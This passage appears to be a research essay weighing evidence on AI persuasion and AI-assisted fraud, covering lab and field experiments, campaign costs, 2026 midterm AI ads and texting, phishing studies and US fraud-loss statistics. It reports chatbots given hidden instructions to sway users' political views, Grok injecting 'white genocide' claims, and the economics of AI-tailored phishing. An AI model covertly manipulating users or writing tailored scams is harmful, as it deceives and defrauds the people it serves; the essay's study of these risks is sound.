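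In the last of the four experiments with expert persuaders, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, although the total it collected was not, because some people would have given anyway.

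Both experiments tested only small requests. Signing took a minute and required an email address, and participants had only just received the £1. Neither experiment shows that AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings. The canvassers also had to type, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that humans may do better face to face, or with people who already know and trust them.

### How long the effects last

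In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the American election experiment, about a third remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the experiments with expert persuaders in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

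How much this fading matters depends on what the sender wants. A fraudster needs the effect to last only until the victim pays. A political campaign needs it to last until polling day, so a conversation in the final week matters much more than one months earlier. Someone who wants to change a society's opinions permanently would have to keep the conversations going, and no one has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or people get used to them.

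### What the experiments hold fixed

All the British experiments recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had agreed to take part and set aside the time, and they were required to exchange at least two messages. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the researchers also excluded people who failed a check on whether they were engaging. No one joined the conversation to argue the other side. Random assignment makes the comparison between AI and humans fair under these conditions, but it can't show how many people would start such a conversation on their own or stay in it for 14 minutes.

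The payments to participants give a rough idea of what that attention costs. At about £12 an hour, 14 minutes cost £2.80. The AI's side of the conversation would cost about 20 cents at the late-2026 prices of OpenAI's flagship model. Attention would then make up roughly 95% of the total, much as in the invented campaign that spent $95 of every $100 on it. A campaign would also have to win over people who, unlike these participants, had not already volunteered for a study.

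## Why do large effects in experiments shrink outside them?

Effects shrink outside experiments mainly because people rarely have the kind of conversation that produced them. In ordinary use, a given political topic seldom comes up, and when it does, the chatbot may write only a few sentences about it. In the best test so far, a chatbot that quietly argued for its side for eight weeks had about a tenth as much effect on its users' views as a single openly persuasive conversation.

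### Receiving a message before accepting it

People have to receive a message before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take this two-step view from the political scientist John Zaller and point out that research on AI persuasion has mostly measured the second step. If a share *r* of the public receives a message that moves those people by *a* points on average, the public as a whole moves by *r* × *a* points. In experiments, *r* is 1 because researchers pay people to take part, but a campaign has to find its own audience. If its AI moves people by 13 points but only one voter in a hundred talks to it, the average shift across all voters is 0.13 points.

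### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues first tested acceptance by comparing AI chatbots with campaign-style videos in two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants. One experiment used a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The other used real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbots, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than the videos. The teacher's video and the chatbot each raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points five weeks later.

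The researchers then measured the cost of starting such a conversation by running an advert on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with the AI. The advert cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message, or $3.63 per conversation. Running the AI added about 5 cents per conversation, for a total of $3.68. If a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points, a campaign needs 20 conversations to gain one lasting supporter, at a cost of about $74.

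The AI accounts for just over 1% of the $74 cost of persuading a voter, so making the AI free would lower that cost to $73.

Chen and colleagues also tried a Meta advert that offered people $1 to chat, and worked out the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a paid research panel. For comparison, they estimated the cost of persuading people with unskippable YouTube adverts.

| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per person reached | Lasting effect assumed, in points | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated ceiling, in voters |
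|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 | 21,000 |
| Meta advert, then AI chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 | – |
| Meta advert with $1 reward, then AI chat | $2.64 | 5 | $53 | 57,000 |
| Prolific, then AI chat | $2.39 | 5 | $48 | 5,500 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the journal version gives almost the same range for AI, $48 to $75. Chen and colleagues describe these as costs per vote, but they measured support for a policy, which is usually easier to change than someone's choice of candidate.

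The $53 figure is probably too low. It includes all 102 people who typed anything, but only 73 of them wrote a second message. The 5-point effect comes from the survey experiments, where a typical participant wrote four messages. Counting only the 73 raises the cost to about $73, so the reward brought in more people who left after one message but hardly made persuasion cheaper.

Each ceiling is the number of people a method could reach multiplied by the share it would persuade. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 5% of them would give 5,500 supporters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advert with the reward, and 73 of them (about 0.9%) had a conversation of at least two messages. If a campaign showed the advert to 130 million American adults and they responded at the same rate, it would get about 1.1 million conversations and, at 5%, 57,000 lasting supporters.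 A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people, and an effect of 0.05 percentage points would give 21,000 supporters.

Chen and colleagues conclude that conventional adverts are easier to scale up. Their table of possibilities doesn't clearly support that, since the Meta campaign has the higher maximum. But the campaign would reach that maximum only after showing the advert to half the country's adults, and the calculation extrapolates from 8,253 people to 130 million. The adverts also came from a university, and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other senders.

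### The assumption behind the $100

The comparison between $74 and $100 depends almost entirely on how much of an advert's effect remains outside the survey. Participants had to watch the videos and knew they should pay attention, while people waiting for a YouTube clip to start may be looking at something else. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how large the effect would be in the real world. The answers ranged from 1% to 60% of the effect in the survey, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, in their calculation.

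For the chatbot, they assumed that 100% of the effect would survive.

If adverts keep a share *d* of their 5-point effect, each persuaded voter costs $0.05/(0.05 × *d*), or $1/*d*. That cost is $100 if they keep 1%, about $7 at the median expert's 14%, and less than $2 at 60%. The $7 figure is a tenth of the cost of the Meta chatbot, and adverts become cheaper than every version of the chatbot once they keep a little over 2% of their effect. At 14%, the ceiling for a month of YouTube would rise from 21,000 to 294,000.

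The assumed price of adverts skews the comparison further. A thousand views cost $2.70 to $8.10 according to Google's figures, but Chen and colleagues used $50, which campaign professionals told them was typical in the 2024 election.

There were reasons for these choices. Field experiments have often found that campaigning changes very few minds, and experts tend to overestimate how persuasive messages are. Assuming the worst for adverts also makes sense for researchers who don't want to understate the threat from AI. But the result then shows only that the chatbot's advantage is modest even under assumptions that strongly favour it. It isn't evidence that AI persuades voters more cheaply than advertising does.

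A chatbot would probably lose some of its effect too. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people who came through Prolific. If the lasting effect were half as large, the cost per persuaded voter would double to about $147. But people who click on an invitation to chat have chosen to be there, so a chatbot should lose less of its effect than an advert that people sit through. AI has also become more persuasive since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a newer model doubled the lasting effect, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to about $37, still five times the median expert's estimate for an advert.

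### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Companies that run popular chatbots already have their users' attention. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Users could hardly miss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a subtler attempt would work. (Kalla also worked on the study of costs.)

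Researchers built a chatbot service that resembled ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do this whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, but at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without those instructions. In the final survey, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

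Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected views on it to be easy to change. Few Americans have thought hard about it, and it fits into everyday conversations about work and money. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would normally get.

| Result | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One overt conversation |
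|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and 0.034 of one is tiny. Velez and colleagues compare it to the effect of a campaign advert on how favourably people see a candidate. They call the result statistically significant, but it is only barely so, because they tested for a shift in one direction and the confidence interval touches zero. The 1-point change in support could easily be due to chance.

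The two AI models that the service used were much more persuasive in a separate test on Prolific, where one conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. Both effects are also well above the 0.36 from an overt conversation with voters in the field experiment. The tests may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that people on paid research panels are unusually easy to persuade or unusually attentive.

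### Where the effect went

Many users never received the message. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of conversations in the group with the hidden instructions, and 40% of the group never encountered it. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of it, so to increase exposure the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% of the group would have taken another 11 weeks.

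Velez and colleagues estimate that the chatbot had an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people it tried to persuade. That is double the overall effect, which includes people it never tried to persuade, but still less than a fifth of the effect of an overt conversation. Failing to reach people therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between the overall effect and the effect of an overt conversation, and most of the gap arose among people who did receive the message.

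One reason is that the hidden group received so little persuasion, with a median of 54 words about basic income in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Another is timing, because the researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, while a user in the hidden group might have seen the last mention weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of that survey, the adjusted effect was 0.14, about two-fifths of the overt effect. Taken at face value, the tenfold gap is the product of a factor of two for people never reached, another two for fading and about two and a half for the weaker message. Velez and colleagues warn against reading the one-day figure as causal, because people's own behaviour determined who was in that group.

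The overt effect would presumably fade too. If it faded as fast as GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 British experiments, about 40% would remain after a month, and the gap would be closer to fourfold.

Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of hidden persuasion built up over time. The effect was also no larger among users whose earlier conversations suggested that they would give the chatbot more openings. The third of users with the most predicted openings averaged 1.9 persuasive conversations in eight weeks, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest. With an overall effect of 0.034, the experiment could hardly have detected a difference between these groups even if every extra conversation had added to the effect.

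### What a company would risk

Even though the chatbot was restrained, its users rated it as more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs. Each difference was a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. Its users were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger from AI persuasion. They argue that a company would have to raise politics more often or argue harder to have a larger effect, which would make the attempt easier to detect and regulate and more likely to drive users away. They add that even the small effect they found could matter in a close election.

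The evidence that users would leave is weak. People in the hidden group trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers were paying them to use it, so their behaviour couldn't show much about whether they would have stayed by choice.

The researchers changed only the chatbot's standing instructions, whereas a determined company could also train its model to be more persuasive. Participants had used the service for only a month before the persuasion began, and they knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasive messages. But the effect would probably have been smaller on a more divisive issue, because people's views on such issues are harder to change.

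### The 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns used AI on a large scale for the first time in the 2026 midterms. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the adverts. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had helped make them, according to a report described by Rogelberg (2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

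That money mostly paid for people to see the adverts. In early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted 164 adverts made or enhanced with AI, with average spending of about half a million dollars each. The count is a minimum because it includes only the adverts the project had identified. Total spending on political adverts had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the known AI adverts made up less than 3% of it.

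Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters, which is closer to what the persuasion experiments tested. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* explains that a human nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Few voters reply. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the voters it texted responded, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, if a campaign texted a million voters, 17,000 would reply and at most 3,400 would stay engaged that long.

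Other campaigns had similar results. A group supporting Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. It told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 responded, or about 1%. A partner at Vector Political, which sells AI texting, gave NPR a response rate of 5% to 10%, but also said that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both figures could be right if the firm texted each person several times.

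At a 1.7% response rate, a campaign sends about 59 texts for each reply, so texting starts conversations more cheaply than the Meta advert as long as a text costs less than about 6 cents. But it can't reach most voters. Even if all 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin had the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues measured, they would have won about 500 supporters, too few to explain Taylor's large margin of victory.

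### Do the results show that AI persuasion failed?

Tadepalli argues that if AI could persuade voters in the real world as it does in experiments, the midterms should have shown it. Republicans did most of the spending on AI adverts, so they should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead they lost badly, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Campaigns acknowledged that the AI adverts hadn't been very effective. Tadepalli argues that people are unusually easy to persuade in experiments because they volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly.

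The results do count against a very large effect, because a ten-point shift across the whole electorate from AI adverts would have been hard to miss. But a four-point polling error can easily hide a small effect. Suppose AI adverts gained Republicans half a point after the last polls. Without them, the polls would have underestimated Democrats by four and a half points instead of four, and no one could have told the difference. Anyone the adverts persuaded earlier would already have appeared in the polls as a Republican voter.

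The comparison with the polls also leaves out the ordinary adverts that AI adverts replaced. Without AI, campaigns would presumably have spent most of the $187 million on ordinary adverts, so AI added only the difference in effect between the two. If AI adverts were 10% more persuasive than ordinary ones, using them would have had the same effect as spending another $19 million on ordinary adverts, which is less than 0.3% of what campaigns spent in total.

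The party split in advert spending is weak evidence of which side gained from AI conversations. A 30-second advert has no room for the dozens of claims that seem to give AI its edge over human persuaders in conversation, and Republicans were not the only ones to use AI texting. The group that used it in Wisconsin was aligned with the Democrats, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who used chatbots despite being "personally pretty against AI".

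Tadepalli's conclusion may still be right. The response rates support it better than the election results do, because they show directly how few voters had a conversation. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion. It argues that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals in the real world, but that its persuasive ability is much harder to measure than its ability in mathematics or hacking.

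### When people bring the question themselves

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Simon, who also co-wrote the reviews of misinformation and the 2024 elections, expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion, including beneficial persuasion, for the foreseeable future.

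The main objection is that attention may not stay expensive. In the calculation by Chen and colleagues, almost all of the $3.68 paid for getting someone to start talking. If a person opens a chatbot and asks about a political issue, that cost disappears and only the 5 cents for the AI remain. If the lasting effect were still 5 points, persuading a voter would cost $1 instead of $74, which is less than persuading one with adverts, going by the median expert's estimate. Only the company that runs the chatbot gets this price directly, but others could benefit if they can influence the chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues mention growing concern about attempts to do this by feeding chatbots biased sources.

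So far, people don't often ask chatbots about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, a little over a month before the midterms. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, the user asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in 5.75%.

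These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who have such conversations could be much higher. If the topics were spread evenly across users, which they almost certainly aren't, someone who has 200 conversations a year would have about one on elections and more than eleven on political or social issues. Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics to be mostly those who follow it closely, whose views are the hardest to change. People who ask a chatbot whom to vote for seem less likely to have such fixed views, since someone with firm views would have little reason to ask.

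Another part of the same field experiment suggests how much opinions could shift when the topic does come up. Before the main test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Half talked to a version instructed to present social media favourably, and the rest to one that gave a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income. Three weeks later, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained.

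Velez and colleagues regard this as close to overt persuasion, because they had told participants what to discuss. But a user who asks a chatbot about a candidate has also chosen the topic, and can't see the instructions behind the answer. If enough users asked, a company that wrote those instructions wouldn't need to bring up politics or argue openly.

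## Does cheaper deception lead to more fraud?

Cheaper deception makes more people worth defrauding, but losses should grow more slowly than the number of attempts, because criminals expect to gain less from the people they add than from those they already target. Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, three times as much as in 2021. Losses from complaints that mention AI make up 4% of that sum. No one has measured how much of the rest involved AI, or how much of the $20.9 billion people would have lost without AI.

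People's limited attention constrains fraud less than it constrains political campaigns, because fraud can profit from a much lower success rate. Emptying one bank account for every ten thousand emails may be very profitable, whereas a campaign that wins over one voter in ten thousand has wasted its money.

### Which people are worth attacking

Attacking someone is profitable if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost of the attempt. If a scam works on one person in 200 and brings in $400 each time it works, an attempt is worth $2 on average. A criminal will make the attempt if it costs $1 but not if it costs $3.

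The criminal's expected gain differs from person to person, since some people are easier to fool and some have more to lose. Suppose that in a population of a million, this gain follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $1, so most people are worth less than a dollar to the criminal and a few are worth much more. If an attempt costs *c* dollars, the share of people worth attacking is e^(−*c*), and losses average (1 + *c*)e^(−*c*) dollars per person in the population. The table shows what happens when the cost falls from $5 to $0.05, and when people then become half as likely to fall for each attempt.

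| | $5 per attempt | $0.05 per attempt | $0.05, with warier people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worth attacking | 6,700 | 951,000 | 905,000 |
| Total losses | $40,400 | $999,000 | $498,000 |
| Average loss per person attacked | $6.00 | $1.05 | $0.55 |
| Criminals' profit | $6,700 | $951,000 | $452,000 |

Criminals attack 141 times as many people, but losses rise only about 25-fold because the new targets are worth much less. Profit rises as steeply as the number of targets, so the incentive to take up fraud grows faster than the harm to victims.

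Wariness that halves criminals' success rate limits the rise in losses to about 12-fold, but it protects people less than it would have when attempts were expensive. At $5 per attempt, it would have cut losses from $40,400 to about $250, because almost no one would have been worth targeting. At 5 cents, it halves what criminals take but spares only 5% of their targets from attack.

How much losses rise depends heavily on the initial cost of an attack. If the cost falls from 50 cents to half a cent, also a hundredfold drop, losses rise by only 10%, because most people were already worth attacking at 50 cents. Bulk spam has cost almost nothing per recipient for decades, so AI should have a larger effect on kinds of fraud that used to take hours of work.

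How much losses rise when attempts get cheaper also depends on how unequal the gains are. If gains follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5 and the same mean of $1, a few targets are very valuable, and criminals paying $5 per attempt would already take about a quarter of all the available money. Cutting the cost to 5 cents would then raise losses only about fourfold.

The example assumes that criminals know what each person is worth to them. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attacks requiring work on each person are profitable only when a few people are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can identify them. If the criminals couldn't tell people apart, they would attack no one if each attack cost $5 and everyone if it cost 5 cents, because the average person is worth $1 to them.

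Finding out about people used to be expensive too. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the names are worth. That calculation has changed for anything people post in public. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, AI models wrote tailored emails using as few as ten of a person's Instagram posts.

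### Why scammers write implausible emails

Herley (2012), in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, explains why a scammer might want to send an email that most people find absurd, such as a stranger's request for help moving millions of dollars out of Nigeria. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence, and most people who reply to a believable email will become suspicious before they pay. An absurd story puts them off at the start and leaves the scammer with the most gullible. In a passage quoted by Bitdefender, Herley says that a less outlandish email would attract more replies, including more from people who would pay, but would earn less overall.

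An invented example shows how this can happen and what changes when AI handles the correspondence. A scammer sends a million emails, and each victim eventually pays $2,000.

| | Outlandish email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 1,500 |
| Victims | 10 | 20 |
| Profit if each reply takes $20 of work | $18,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $0.20 | $19,980 | $39,700 |

When human labour costs $20 per reply, the outlandish email earns more, even though it catches half as many victims. The plausible email earns more once following up a reply costs less than about $14. At 20 cents, roughly what a 14-minute conversation with OpenAI's flagship model would cost, the plausible email earns twice as much.

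In this example, AI doubles the number of victims without making the scammer more persuasive. It also draws 15 times as many people into a conversation with a criminal and takes away an easy warning sign from everyone else. Herley also shows that when potential victims are rare, a scammer can profitably attack only a small fraction of them. If conversations were cheap, scammers could profitably search for victims in groups they used to leave alone.

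Even if AI makes deception cheaper, scammers still have to collect the money without getting caught. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* argues that many attacks are technically possible but make no economic sense once such constraints are included. Independent scammers also compete for the same victims, whose savings can be stolen only once. According to a summary of a talk by Herley on TV Worldwide, this competition lowers the return for each attacker.

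### What phishing experiments found

By 2024, AI could write tailored phishing emails that worked as well as an expert's. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each person received one of four kinds of phishing email. Among those who got a generic email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited.

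With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for automated emails could plausibly be from 35% to 71%. The gap between 12% and 54% mostly reflects tailoring and better writing, both known to work long before chatbots, rather than the effect of AI, because the human experts achieved it too. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* cites an earlier finding that using information about people's social networks raised the success of phishing from 16% to 72%. A rate of 54% also isn't unusual for phishing on a campus. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), researchers sent three human-written phishing emails to 1,350 students, and 55% clicked, with rates from 42% to 78% depending on the email.

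AI made tailoring cheap. The automated tool looked up each person and wrote the email for about four cents. To estimate the profit from each kind of email, Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful attack and that each successful attack brings in $136. The costs below use the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour.

| | Generic email | Human expert | Automated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
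| Working time charged per email | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Expected revenue per email | $0.37 | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Cost per email | $1.38 | $2.75 | $0.14 |
| Profit per hour | −$4 | −$2 | $95 |

The expected revenue is almost the same for the expert and the AI, but only the AI costs less than the revenue it is expected to bring in. The criminal in the invented example faced the same decision, but here some of the numbers come from an experiment.

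But the comparison understates the human expert's profit. The estimate includes half an hour of work for every recipient, but everyone in the expert group received the same email, an invitation to join a research project. Dividing the half hour among them gives just over a minute each and a profit of roughly $80 an hour. The generic email should cost even less per person, because it is meant to be written only once. However, Heiding and colleagues say the expert's email would probably not suit a larger and more varied group. AI's advantage is therefore in writing to many different people, and it may be small for a group with similar interests.

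Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the automated tool also costs $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time. A criminal would have to target 10,213 people to recover that cost if 2.35% of clicks paid off, 2,859 if 7.9% did and 54,123 if 0.6% did.

The result depends entirely on these conversion rates, which come from legitimate marketing because no credible figures existed for fraud. If 0.235% of clicks paid off, a tenth of the middle rate, the criminal would need about 520,000 targets. Below 0.2%, no number of targets would be enough. (Without the minute of labour charged for each automated email, that limit would be about 0.07%.) The middle rate may well be much too high for mass email. It implies that one recipient in 80 loses money, while the spam campaign Schneier described made one sale for every 12.5 million emails. The two are not directly comparable, because that campaign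 sold products to strangers and had to get past spam filters, but the gap is very large.

Newer work on tailored phishing has measured what people think of AI-written emails, without sending the emails to anyone's inbox. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* compared about 18,000 AI-written emails with 4,000 real phishing emails. People in its user study found the AI-written emails more convincing and less suspicious.

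In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers phishing emails that drew on increasing amounts of information about them, from the name of their workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. With each of the three steps up in detail, the odds that someone said they'd open the link rose by 28%, so the odds for the most detailed emails were about twice those for the least detailed. Ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by only 2.4 points out of 100 per step. Participants knew all the emails were fake, and they may act differently when busy at work than they said they would.

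Personal details helped when they fitted the person's job and routines, but wrong or vague ones raised suspicion. An attacker therefore gains little from cheap research unless it is accurate. Heiding and colleagues' tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of participants and identified the wrong person for 4%.

### How much Americans lost in 2025

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists phishing and similar impersonation as the most common crime, with 19% of complaints but only 1% of losses. The average loss was about $1,100, compared with $118,500 for investment scams. Some phishing leads to larger crimes that the FBI counts under other headings, because it assigns each complaint only one crime type. But most of the money is lost to scams that depend on a long conversation, so AI could add more to losses by keeping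 up those conversations than by writing the first email.

Estimates of American fraud losses in 2025 range from $16 billion to $148 billion, mainly because some count only reported losses and others try to include unreported ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports with losses of $15.9 billion. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 adults and estimated a total of $68 billion. Most of the respondents' losses would never have reached a federal agency. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) multiplied the FBI's total by 7.1 to allow for unreported losses, which gave $148 billion.

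| Source | Total for 2025 | What it counts | Part linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | $15.9 billion | Fraud reported by consumers | Not given |
| FBI | $20.9 billion | Reported internet crime, including losses by businesses | $893 million |
| Gallup | $68 billion | Scams on adults, reported or not | 12% of scams |
| Consumer Federation of America | $148 billion | The FBI's total times 7.1 | $6.3 billion |

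The FBI and FTC totals can't be added together because some losses may appear in both. The FTC's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The totals also cover different kinds of crime. The FBI's includes $3 billion that businesses lost to fraudulent payment requests, as well as crimes such as ransomware, while the FTC's covers reports of consumer fraud both online and offline.

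Gallup estimated total losses by multiplying the share of adults who said a scam had cost them money in 2025 (5.8%) by the adult population (267 million) and the average loss ($4,371). The average is the least certain of these figures because it is based on about 300 victims and a few very large losses affect it strongly. As a result, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Gallup asked only about the most expensive scam in each household, which would make the total too low. It also left out identity theft and card fraud unless someone had personally tricked the victim.

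Across all the scams people described to Gallup, including those on other members of their households, the median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578. A few large losses make up much of the total, so cheap attacks on everyone else add less to it. The fourfold rise in the example with unequal gains is therefore probably more realistic than the 25-fold rise.

Gallup's estimate of $68 billion fits the official figures fairly well. Victims reported 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement, but about 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. If victims reported a fifth of the $68 billion to a federal agency, the reported losses would be nearly $14 billion, close to the FTC's total.

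The same pattern is a problem for the $148 billion estimate. The Consumer Federation of America bases its multiplier on a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of fraud victims said they had reported the crime to law enforcement. People who lose a lot are more likely to report it, so the share of money that goes unreported should be smaller than the share of victims who don't report. However, some of the 14% would have gone to their local police and never appeared in the FBI's figures, which on its own would make the multiplier too low. The organisation calls its multiplier conservative, noting that some studies find reporting rates of 4% to 5%.

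The FTC's own estimates vary just as widely. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* cites the FTC's estimate that Americans lost $196 billion in 2024, although they reported $12.5 billion, and says that law enforcement agencies believe only 2% to 6.7% of victims report. The FTC estimated that older adults alone lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion that year, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. This eightfold range is too wide to show how much AI has added to the losses.

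### Why AI's share is hard to identify

The FBI first counted AI-related complaints in 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. It received 22,364, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses. AI-related cases made up 7% of all losses from investment scams, 2% from romance scams and 1% from fraudulent payment requests to businesses.

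A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI at all, so a complaint about shares in a fake AI company would count even if no one had used AI to deceive the buyer. But a victim who spent three months chatting with an investment adviser may not know that a language model wrote the messages. The FBI says that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

In Gallup's survey, 12% of victims said that the scam included AI or a deepfake, meaning AI-generated audio or video that imitates a real person. That is more than five times the FBI's share of complaints, though the two groups of victims differ and Gallup, like the FBI, had to rely on what victims noticed. If scams with AI cost victims as much on average as other scams, they would account for about $8 billion of the $68 billion in losses. In the FBI's data, scams with AI cost almost twice as much, about $40,000 compared with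 $20,700, partly because a fifth of them are investment scams.

Another problem with the Consumer Federation of America's $6.3 billion figure is that its multiplier doesn't account for victims who complained to the FBI without knowing that AI was involved, although it does account for those who never complained.

Many scams that used AI would have succeeded without it, so even a perfect count of them would not show how much harm AI has added. The $893 million is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for that added harm.

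Losses reported to the FBI show no sign that AI has changed which age groups lose money. People aged 60 and over bore 37% of all reported losses and 39% of the AI-related ones.

### What else explains the growth

Reported losses grew faster in percentage terms before chatbots became popular. According to the FBI, they rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and over the next three years losses grew by about 27% a year. In dollars, the increase was slightly larger after 2022, at $3.5 billion a year compared with $3 billion before. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without AI, but losses did not jump suddenly when ChatGPT came out.

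The average loss has also risen, but it should have fallen if criminals were mainly using cheaper attacks to add less valuable targets, as in the invented example. Between 2024 and 2025, complaints to the FBI rose by 17% and losses by 26%, so the average loss rose by about 7%. The FTC attributes the growth in its own figures partly to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

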